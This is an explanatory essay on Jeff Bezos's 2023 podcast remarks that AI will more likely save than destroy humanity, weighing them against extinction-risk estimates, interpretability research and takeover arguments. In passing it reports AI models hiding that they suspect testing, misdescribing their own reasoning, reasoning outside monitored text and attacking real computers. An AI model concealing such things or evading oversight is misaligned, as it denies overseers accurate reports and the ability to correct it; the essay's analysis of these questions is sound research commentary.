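# Jeff Bezos on Lex Fridman's podcast: is AI more likely to save humanity than destroy it?

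## What Bezos said, and the debate he was entering

Jeff Bezos founded Amazon, the online retailer and cloud-computing company, and Blue Origin, which builds rockets. On 14 December 2023 he appeared on episode 405 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series, and spent about ten minutes discussing artificial intelligence (AI) with Fridman, a computer scientist. Bezos said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are discoveries rather than inventions, and that AI is much more likely to help and save humanity than to hurt and destroy it. Earlier that year, some of the most eminent AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly named human extinction as a risk of AI.

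The episode, *Jeff Bezos* (Fridman, 2023), lasts two hours and twenty minutes and is mostly about rockets and Amazon. The outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast website has no chapter on AI. In the podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, which comes with a warning that it may contain errors, the AI exchange runs from 1:44:41 to 1:54:48, in a chapter called "Principles". It comes about nine minutes later in the audio version. The technology news site GeekWire highlighted the exchange on the day of release. Two days later, *Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk say human population not nearly big enough* (Mollman, 2023) was instead about Bezos's wish for a trillion humans.

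A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. This learning, called training, automatically adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until its output scores well. A capability is something a trained model can do, whether or not its makers planned or foresaw it.

### The exchange

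Bezos had just explained that people invent tools and the tools then change people. His examples were the video game Tetris, whose players see falling blocks when they close their eyes, and the phone, which he thinks shortens attention spans. Fridman then asked how AI will change us.

Bezos did not really answer that question. He began by saying that language models are "incredibly powerful" and that to believe otherwise "is to bury your head in the sand". Then he called them discoveries, like the moons Galileo saw through his telescope, and contrasted them with the Boeing 787, an engineered object whose designers know how it behaves. With the models, he said, "we're constantly getting surprised by their capabilities".

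Bezos then turned to the dispute over whether the models will be good or bad for humanity. He first conceded that even specialized AI "could be very bad for humanity", because ordinary machine learning could be used in extremely destructive weapons. Such weapons would not require general AI, his term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Researchers usually call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

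Bezos granted this but described himself as "very optimistic". He thought that, "even in the face of all this uncertainty", AI was "much more likely to help us and save us even" than, on balance, to harm and destroy humanity. His reason was that humans already have many ways to make themselves extinct, and AI may help them avoid doing so. He thought people who are "overly concerned" may be overlooking this, though he allowed that "it is a valid debate".

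Next he brought up *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's film about the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In July, the month the film opened, Nolan said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment" (Euronews, 2023). Bezos was fascinated by a part of the film that some of his acquaintances had found boring, the story of the petty official, played by Robert Downey Jr, who spends his career avenging an insult that never took place. Bezos concluded that humans are not "mature enough to handle these technologies". He had been speaking of nuclear weapons, and he went straight on to AI without saying whether his conclusion applied to it too.

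Bezos said only that a lot of things would have to happen before general AI exists, possibly with agency (the ability to pursue goals through its own actions). In the meantime, he expected better medicines and better tools for developing further technology. He foresaw "really remarkable advances" over the next 10 and 20 years, but said no one knows how quickly they will come.

Fridman did not press him on any of this and returned to the idea of discovery. Bezos then discussed what current methods lack. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while AI systems use many kilowatts for equivalent tasks. Self-driving cars need billions of miles of practice, far more than the average 16-year-old needs to learn to drive. Bezos inferred from this that researchers still have some tricks to learn and that progress is not "just a question of scaling things up", meaning building larger models with more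 data and computing power. He immediately added that scaling up also seems to bring "huge dividends". When Fridman complained that the models invent plausible falsehoods, Bezos said they need to learn to say "I don't know" more often, and that he knew several humans with the same problem.

The last few minutes were about Amazon's products. Bezos said Alexa, the company's voice assistant, was "about to get a lot smarter". Amazon was also building its own large model, Titan, and a service, Bedrock, that lets companies use such models with their own data without that data ending up in the model. Fridman closed by asking whether people and robots will have romances, as in the film *Her*. Bezos said some will.

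### The wording of the claim

Summaries of the interview tend to keep only the most dramatic verb, "save". The website BreezyScroll, for instance, reported that Bezos thinks AI is more likely to save humanity than to harm it. But Bezos said "help" first and "save" second, and the stray "even" in the transcript most naturally belongs with "save", so that the sentence means AI will help us and may even save us. A series of better medicines would be enough for AI to have helped us, but it would save us only if it prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Someone could therefore be confident that AI will help us and still doubt that it will save us.

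Bezos also put no number on his claim. "Much more likely" could mean odds of ten to one, which would terrify anyone worried about extinction, or odds of a million to one, which would give them little reason to worry. He didn't specify a period for the comparison either, and mentioned 10 and 20 years only in connection with technical advances. Much later in the interview, Fridman asked whether humans will still be here when the 10,000-Year Clock runs out, referring to a mechanical clock that Bezos is helping to build inside a Texas mountain. "I think so," Bezos answered, though he did not know how people will have changed themselves by then. This was the closest he came to forecasting human survival, and the question was not about AI.

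### The warnings of 2023

The debate that Bezos called valid had grown very quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would agree on shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them. The signatories objected to a race to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", but they did not want to halt AI research in general.

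Nine months later, Bezos told Fridman something similar about being constantly surprised. He and the signatories agreed that the makers of these models do not fully understand them, but only the signatories thought this was a reason to stop.

The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Early signatories included the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

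On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton confirmed that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the groundwork on neural networks, which include language models. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* reports that he left to speak freely about the risks, not to criticize Google, which he said had acted "very responsibly". According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he expected convincing fake images and text to leave people unable to tell what is true, worried about lost jobs, and saw no easy way to keep the technology from people who would misuse it. He had also stopped believing that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He thought scientists should not scale AI up further until they understand whether they can control it.

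Writers on AI risk usually distinguish misuse from loss of control. In a case of misuse, the system does what a malicious or reckless person wants. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers and users intend, and loss of control happens when that work fails. The fear is that a badly aligned system will be more capable than the people trying to correct it, since a less capable one would be only a nuisance. The weapons Bezos mentioned are an example of misuse, and he said almost nothing in the interview about loss of control.

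The third and shortest warning was the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out within a stated period, from AI or any other cause. The statement gives neither a period nor a probability, so it is as vague as Bezos was in this respect.

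The statement's force came from its signatories. They included Hinton and Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bill Gates, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. The release was published two months before the film came out and more than six months before Bezos used it to make a different point.

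Altman signed the statement, although he had criticized the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". As Fortune (2023) remarked, 22 words hardly contain more nuance. But the statement required less of its signatories, who could sign in May and go on training larger models in June, as the companies did. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more than it had in 2023, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The Daily Beast quotes both Bengio and Russell in favor of the 2025 statement.

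### Who was "overly concerned"?

Bezos named nobody, and he mentioned neither the letter nor the statement. In 2018 he had dismissed the idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone as "overhyped", according to The Obsolete Newsletter, so he probably had fears of an AI takeover in mind. He could still have been referring to a wide range of people.

Bezos may have meant the signatories of the March letter, who wanted to slow the work down, but they hadn't forgotten the benefits, since their letter says that "Humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI." The description fits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, somewhat better. He argued that the March letter did not go far enough and that the pause should be indefinite, and he also signed the May statement. Or Bezos may have meant the general public. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which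 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

The phrase fits the company heads least well. They had signed a warning about extinction, but they were also spending heavily to build the technology. Amazon was funding some of that work, with about $4 billion invested in Amodei's Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024). Signing the May statement also didn't imply a belief that disaster was the likelier outcome. Altman signed it, and in November, a month before the Bezos interview, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He and Bezos agreed about which way things will probably go.

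The Center for AI Safety also lists Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, among the AI scientists who had signed the statement by the end of May. Neither he nor Bezos brought it up in their ten minutes on AI.

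## Are large language models discoveries or inventions?

In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Bezos calls Galileo's telescope an invention and the moons of Jupiter seen through it a discovery. He considers large language models closer to discoveries than to inventions like the Boeing 787. GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos on AI* adds that even the models' engineers do not fully understand where the answers come from.

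Bezos hedged this claim more than the headlines suggest. He limited it to models "in their current form", which allows that later ones may be better understood. He also treated the distinction as a matter of degree, mentioning a spectrum and calling the models "much more like discoveries" and "not really engineered objects".

Bezos also treated a language model as a single thing, but his claim is easier to judge for each part of the model separately. The network design and the training procedure are inventions in the ordinary sense. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and programmers wrote the training procedure.

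Nobody wrote the billions of numbers that training produces. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. No programmer had written that method. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it gave the schoolbook explanation about carrying the one, which did not match what they had seen inside. Neither "discovery" nor "invention", Bezos's two words, fits these numbers very well, because companies make them without fully understanding how they work, roughly as brewers made beer before anyone knew what yeast was.

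The capabilities of large language models are most like Jupiter's moons, since people find them by looking. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) took an already trained OpenAI model and added the words "Let's think step by step" before its answers. Its accuracy on one set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The researchers had not changed the model itself, so it could already solve most of these problems.

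### Emergent abilities

When Bezos spoke, researchers were already arguing about whether such surprises were real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the score jumped at about 13 billion parameters.

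Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden leaps in ability to the way tests are scored. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, its score is roughly *p* to the tenth power. As *p* climbs steadily from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, the score goes from 0.6 to 11 to 60 percent, which looks like a sudden leap. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's leap in arithmetic became a smooth climb. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. Their paper won an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in the same week that the Bezos interview came out.

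Later work gave some support to each side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would master it. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

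Some jumps are therefore artifacts of scoring, and researchers can predict some of the others slightly in advance. Bezos's remark still holds, because a smooth curve doesn't help someone who never thought to test for the ability. Before 2022, for example, few people would have thought to plot the effect of telling a model to think step by step.

### Tricks yet to learn

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation used in training. The exponent is about −0.05, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Nobody designed that exponent, which makes it perhaps the best single piece of evidence for calling the models discoveries. This predictable improvement also encouraged companies to pay for ever larger models, and so helped produce the "huge dividends" of scaling that Bezos acknowledged.

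Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. This forecast does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Much of a model's skill at science problems and coding comes from this second stage.

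Reinforcement learning was not new in 2023, but using it to train models to reason at length before answering looks like one of the tricks Bezos thought were still to come. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's combined index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, four months after the interview. Epoch AI says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI did not release its first one until that September.

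Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, so these much stronger models used at most about five times as much compute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that "most" may exclude Anthropic's strongest models.

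Bezos was right about both the missing tricks and the dividends. Scale still matters, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tricks and scale are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help small models a little and large ones a lot. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times the computing power, so a laboratory that never scaled up would hardly notice the improvement.

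Bezos's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He compared the brain's 20 watts with the kilowatts a machine draws, but the machine serves many people at once. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. Most people would need longer than that to write a comparable answer. This comparison excludes the energy used to train the model, but it also excludes the energy it takes to raise a person.

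The 16-year-old driver is a better example, but an imperfect one, because a 16-year-old has had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson. For language, the gap in data is still enormous. A child has heard or read roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments. People evidently learn language in a way that needs far less data.

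### Who chose the behavior?

The main objection to calling language models discoveries is that people had to build ChatGPT, whereas Jupiter's moons existed before anyone saw them. A model behaves as it does partly because a company chose which text to train it on and which answers to reward. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes researchers who develop "methods, environments, and datasets" to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest, and who work on its ideal persona. Discoverers aren't responsible for how their discoveries behave, so a company that calls its product a discovery may be asking not to be blamed for what the product does. Amazon was building its own model when Bezos used the word.

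The best reply is that people can make a thing and still discover what it does. Pfizer's chemists created sildenafil as a heart drug, and men in the early trials reported erections as a side effect, which led the company to sell it as Viagra. Pfizer invented the molecule and discovered the effect, but it is responsible for both. Regulators make drug companies look for unintended effects before a drug goes on sale because nobody can predict them all from the chemical formula. If language models are like this, their makers can fairly call the capabilities discoveries, but they are still responsible for the harm those capabilities do, and they have more testing to do than the makers of a well-understood product.

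The makers' control also has limits, even when they know what they want. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a company's method only hides the knowledge, the company has chosen how its model behaves in ordinary use but not what the model knows.

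### Does anyone know how they work?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, took the opposite view to Bezos. In a November 2023 New Yorker profile, he dismissed the writer's fears with "I know how it works, so there's nothing there". He said AI only processes data and compared it to a microwave oven. The comparison works against him because, by the usual account, the microwave oven came from an accidental discovery, when an engineer working on radar noticed that a candy bar had melted in his pocket.

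Huang is right that engineers know every operation the chips carry out. But they can't predict from this what a model will do next, just as a doctor can't predict what a patient will say from knowing how nerve cells fire. It is odd that Huang and Bezos were both unworried, since Huang was calm because he thought he understood the technology, while Bezos thought nobody did.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained model, has not confirmed what Huang said. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms, but has shifted its priorities toward work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from what Smith and seven colleagues call "ambitious reverse-engineering"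 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey's reason is partly that testers were recently surprised to find Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers rely on that written reasoning to catch bad behavior, so they increasingly need a way to look inside the model.

One such method trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The pair is rewarded when the reconstruction is close. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being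 tested but did not say so. The training doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the whole model. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Nick Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons, the small units in its network, even by the project's most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that in one modern model with 32 billion internal numbers, roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The audits are preliminary, and he calls the idea a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap give it some practical support, since single neurons helped their auditors find hidden behaviors in models. But Bezos's contrast with the 787 is about predicting what the whole system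 will do, and a list of what the parts do is still some way from that.

### "Grown, not crafted"

"We don't want any surprises," Bezos said of the 787, but the plane did produce one. Regulators grounded every 787 in the world in January 2013 after batteries overheated on two of them. Flights resumed that spring, after Boeing had enclosed the batteries in steel boxes but before investigators had settled the cause. In aviation, then, a surprise is a reason to stop flying until someone has at least contained the problem.

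Bezos gave no reason why surprise should be more welcome in AI. The most likely reason is that most of the surprises up to 2023 had been pleasant, because models were more useful than expected. But a useful capability can be dangerous in the wrong hands, and Lindsey mentions some much less pleasant surprises since then, including attacks by AI systems on real computers. Not knowing what a technology will do is also a reason to be less confident in any forecast about it, including the forecast that it is "much more likely" to help.

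Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, share nearly the same premise as Bezos but reach the opposite conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that AI is "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers understand the process that produces a model but not the resulting model. This is very close to what Bezos told Fridman. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already replied to this kind of argument in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argued that developers can inspect and adjust every number in a model and rerun the same situation thousands of times, which gives them far more control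 than any parent or animal breeder has. This is a good reply for behavior in tests, but it is less reassuring if a model can tell when it is being tested.

Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that developers will not get the goals they train for. Training on long, difficult tasks favors systems that keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles, which is all Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say an AI wants something. But training only selects for behavior that scores well, and many different goals could produce that behavior. The pair's main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in a 2025 review that this shows only that alignment will be imperfect, not that it will fail catastrophically. Developers, unlike evolution, can also examine the results and change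 the training. MacAskill seems right that the analogy cannot establish how far an AI's goals will be from the intended ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slightly wrong goals would be fatal even if the system hated no one. Whatever it wants, living humans are unlikely to be the most efficient way to get it, and they occupy land and use energy that it could put to other purposes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned this in a 2023 exchange with Soares. He argued that keeping humanity alive would take a tiny share of such a system's resources, so even a very slight regard for people might be enough. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but that billionaires do not give strangers a billionth of their fortunes just because they can easily afford it. This is true of strangers they care nothing about, but Christiano had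 suggested that the system might care a little. So they disagree about what training puts into a model, which neither of them can yet determine by examining its parameters.

The last step is that humanity gets only one try. People can correct a weak system that goes wrong, but a system strong enough to defeat them would not let them, and methods that worked on the weak one may fail on the strong one. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected in a 2025 review that this depends on a sudden leap in capability, which the book hardly argues for. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can learn from the failures of systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Research on emergent abilities has found real jumps on particular tests, along with some early warning of them, but nobody has shown that a jump on a test of arithmetic or general knowledge resembles a jump in the ability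 to overpower humanity.

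## Is AI more likely to save humanity than to destroy it?

Bezos gave Fridman his reasons for optimism in a few loose sentences. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

1. Humans already have many ways to make themselves extinct.
2. AI may help them avoid some of these.
3. People who worry a great deal about AI leave this benefit out.
4. Large benefits, such as better medicines, will come before general AI does.
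5. So AI is much more likely to help and save humanity than to hurt and destroy it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the premises is about how much danger AI adds. Someone who gave AI a 90 percent chance of killing everyone could still agree that humans are a danger to themselves, that AI may help with this, and that the medicines will come first.

### Two ways to read the claim

Bezos may have meant only that a good outcome from AI is more likely than a catastrophe. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe well below 50 percent can accept that, including many people who are alarmed about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 20 percent for Bengio, 10 to 20 percent for Hinton and 10 to 25 percent for Amodei. All three signed the extinction statement of May 2023, yet they apparently think humanity will probably survive. Hendrycks, at over 80 percent, and Yudkowsky,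 at over 95 percent, think catastrophe is more likely.

Many AI researchers combine optimism with worry in the same way. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, two months before the interview, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject was much more pessimistic. Before the event, they put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 50.5 percent on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though people who choose to attend such events are hardly a random sample.

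On this reading Bezos was probably right, but he gave the worriers no reason to worry less.

The other reading is that AI lowers the total risk of extinction from all causes. This is a much stronger claim, but it fits his reasoning better. He said the worriers were missing "part of the equation", which was AI's help in keeping humanity from destroying itself. Weighing that help against the danger requires comparing a world with advanced AI to a world without it, where humanity could still die out from other causes.

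### How much risk could AI add?

Some simple algebra shows what the stronger claim requires. Let *r* be the chance that humanity dies out from other causes within a century if nobody builds advanced AI. Let *s* be the share of that risk that AI would remove, and *a* the new risk that AI would add. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving is 1 − *r* without AI and (1 − *a*)(1 − *r* + *rs*) with it. AI therefore lowers the total risk only if

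*a* < *rs* / (1 − *r* + *rs*).

When the risks are small, the denominator is close to 1, so AI has to remove about as much risk as it adds.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His definition includes the permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Engineered pandemics came next, at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports, and climate change at about the same. All the risks other than AI add up to roughly 9 percent.

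If *r* is 9 percent, an AI that removed every other risk would leave the total risk unchanged if it added 9 percent of its own, slightly less than Ord's estimate of 10. If it removed only half of the other risk, it could add no more than about 5 percent. These figures are only illustrative. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning not to treat his numbers as precise. He said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude, so the difference between 9 and 10 isn't meaningful. But if the two risks are similar in size, AI has to remove nearly all of the other risk to avoid raising the total.

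Nuclear weapons, the danger Bezos talked about most, make little difference to the answer. On Ord's figures, an AI that made extinction by nuclear war impossible would still raise the overall risk of extinction if it introduced a new risk of more than about 0.1 percent. Ord accepts that a nuclear war could kill billions, but he thinks it would probably leave survivors. Preventing one would be an enormous benefit even if humanity's survival didn't depend on it.

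A low estimate of the risk from AI doesn't settle the matter either, because people who think AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity tend to think the same of other causes. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent from all causes and 0.38 percent from AI. Subtracting one median from the other is rough, but it leaves about 0.6 percent for everything else, and AI would have to remove some 60 percent of that to offset the risk it adds.

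Several changes to the inputs would help Bezos:

- **A tiny risk from AI.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives under 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. At that level, AI would need to remove only about a thousandth of Ord's other risks.
- **A more dangerous world without AI.** If *r* were 30 percent and AI removed half of it, AI could add up to about 18 percent. Ord's estimates already assume that humanity will respond to its dangers, perhaps with AI's help, so the figure without AI may well be higher than 9 percent.
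- **A longer period.** A risk of 9 percent in every century compounds to about 61 percent over a thousand years. If AI removed half of that total, it could add up to 44 percent.

The longer period is perhaps the best argument for Bezos's side, but it supports building AI eventually, not soon. Ord's 9 percent per century is a little under 0.1 percent per year, so waiting ten years would add slightly less than 1 percentage point of risk from other causes. If the wait let researchers cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to 9, that reduction would roughly offset the extra risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines whether an early or a late superintelligence would minimize the total risk, and remarks that researchers have put far more effort into predicting when superintelligence will arrive than into asking which date would be best.

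The inputs also depend on each other. An AI that could keep the peace between nuclear powers, or stop any pandemic, would have to be very capable, and very capable systems are the ones people fear. A weaker AI might add little risk but would also remove little, and it could even increase the other risks. Bezos mentioned very smart weapons, and if AI made such weapons or engineered diseases easier to produce, *s* would be negative.

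### Did the worriers forget the benefits?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the present debate, considered the part of the equation that Bezos thought was missing. Nine years before the interview, he wrote that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity's survival, but he still favored caution. He distinguished state risks, which build up the longer humanity stays in its present condition, from step risks, which come with a change such as the arrival of superintelligence. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 27*, he judged the state risks to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

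People alive today also have a personal reason to want advanced AI soon, since it might save them from dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI cured aging and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building superintelligence would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

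A gamble can raise both the average person's life expectancy and the chance that humanity ends, as this one would at any risk near the 97 percent limit, so this does not show that AI lowers the risk of extinction. Bostrom counts only people who already exist. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had also meant to analyze the risk to humanity as a whole, but had left that for later work that "might never get done". He does not recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. In his fuller models, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, while researchers study the real system. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless calls the paper's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

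A month before the interview, Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who are already comfortable. At two rates economists commonly use, the acceptable risk is 4.9 or 1.9 percent. Even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.1 or 2.6 percent, because money can add only so much to a life. If extra money lost its value much more slowly, a risk of about 35 percent would be acceptable for the faster growth alone.

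Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29.0 or 26.5 percent. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both are about staying alive. So the better medicines that Bezos mentioned could justify a large gamble that a better shopping assistant could not.

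Jones admits that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Most people would probably say that extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. If so, they should accept less risk than his figures suggest. The acceptable risk also depends on who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent can easily be reasonable for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

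### "Mature enough"

Speaking of nuclear weapons, Bezos told Fridman that humans are not "mature enough to handle these technologies". If that is true, it's hard to see why they would be mature enough for AI. Lewis Strauss, the official who fascinated him in *Oppenheimer*, chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. A powerful AI would not have made Strauss less vindictive, and it could have helped him pursue his feud. Bezos's favorite part of the film, taken at face value, supports the people he was disagreeing with.

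The best reply is that AI, unlike a bomb, might supply some of the judgment that humans lack. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could advise leaders on the likely consequences of major decisions and help them coordinate to avoid war. Strauss's grudge rested on a false belief about a conversation between Oppenheimer and Einstein, the kind of mistake a good adviser might correct. On this view, human immaturity is a reason to build AI, and Bezos's two remarks are consistent.

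But the reply assumes that the adviser is aligned, which is the point in dispute, and that people listen to it. In the film, when an aide suggests to Strauss that the two physicists may not have been talking about him at all, Strauss has already ruined Oppenheimer's career and doesn't want to hear it.

Bezos could also have pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so immature people can manage a dangerous technology for a long time. This is encouraging up to a point, but it has helped that bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model's file can copy it, and an AI, unlike a warhead, could pursue goals of its own.

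### Agents arrived early

An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to pursue a goal. Bezos expected the benefits of AI to come first and agents to come late, along with general AI. Three years later, agents are in everyday use, especially for writing software, while people still argue about whether general AI is close.

Bezos was right that the benefits would come before general AI. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has no general intelligence. The gains in mathematics have been even more striking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026), which reports that the three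 were withdrawn because of a sign error. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the results in its discussion of AI risk.

Progress in medicine may be slower. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of general AI will cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. If death rates change dramatically in that period, he thinks they are more likely to rise, for example because AI gives more people the ability to make biological weapons or helps trigger a major war.

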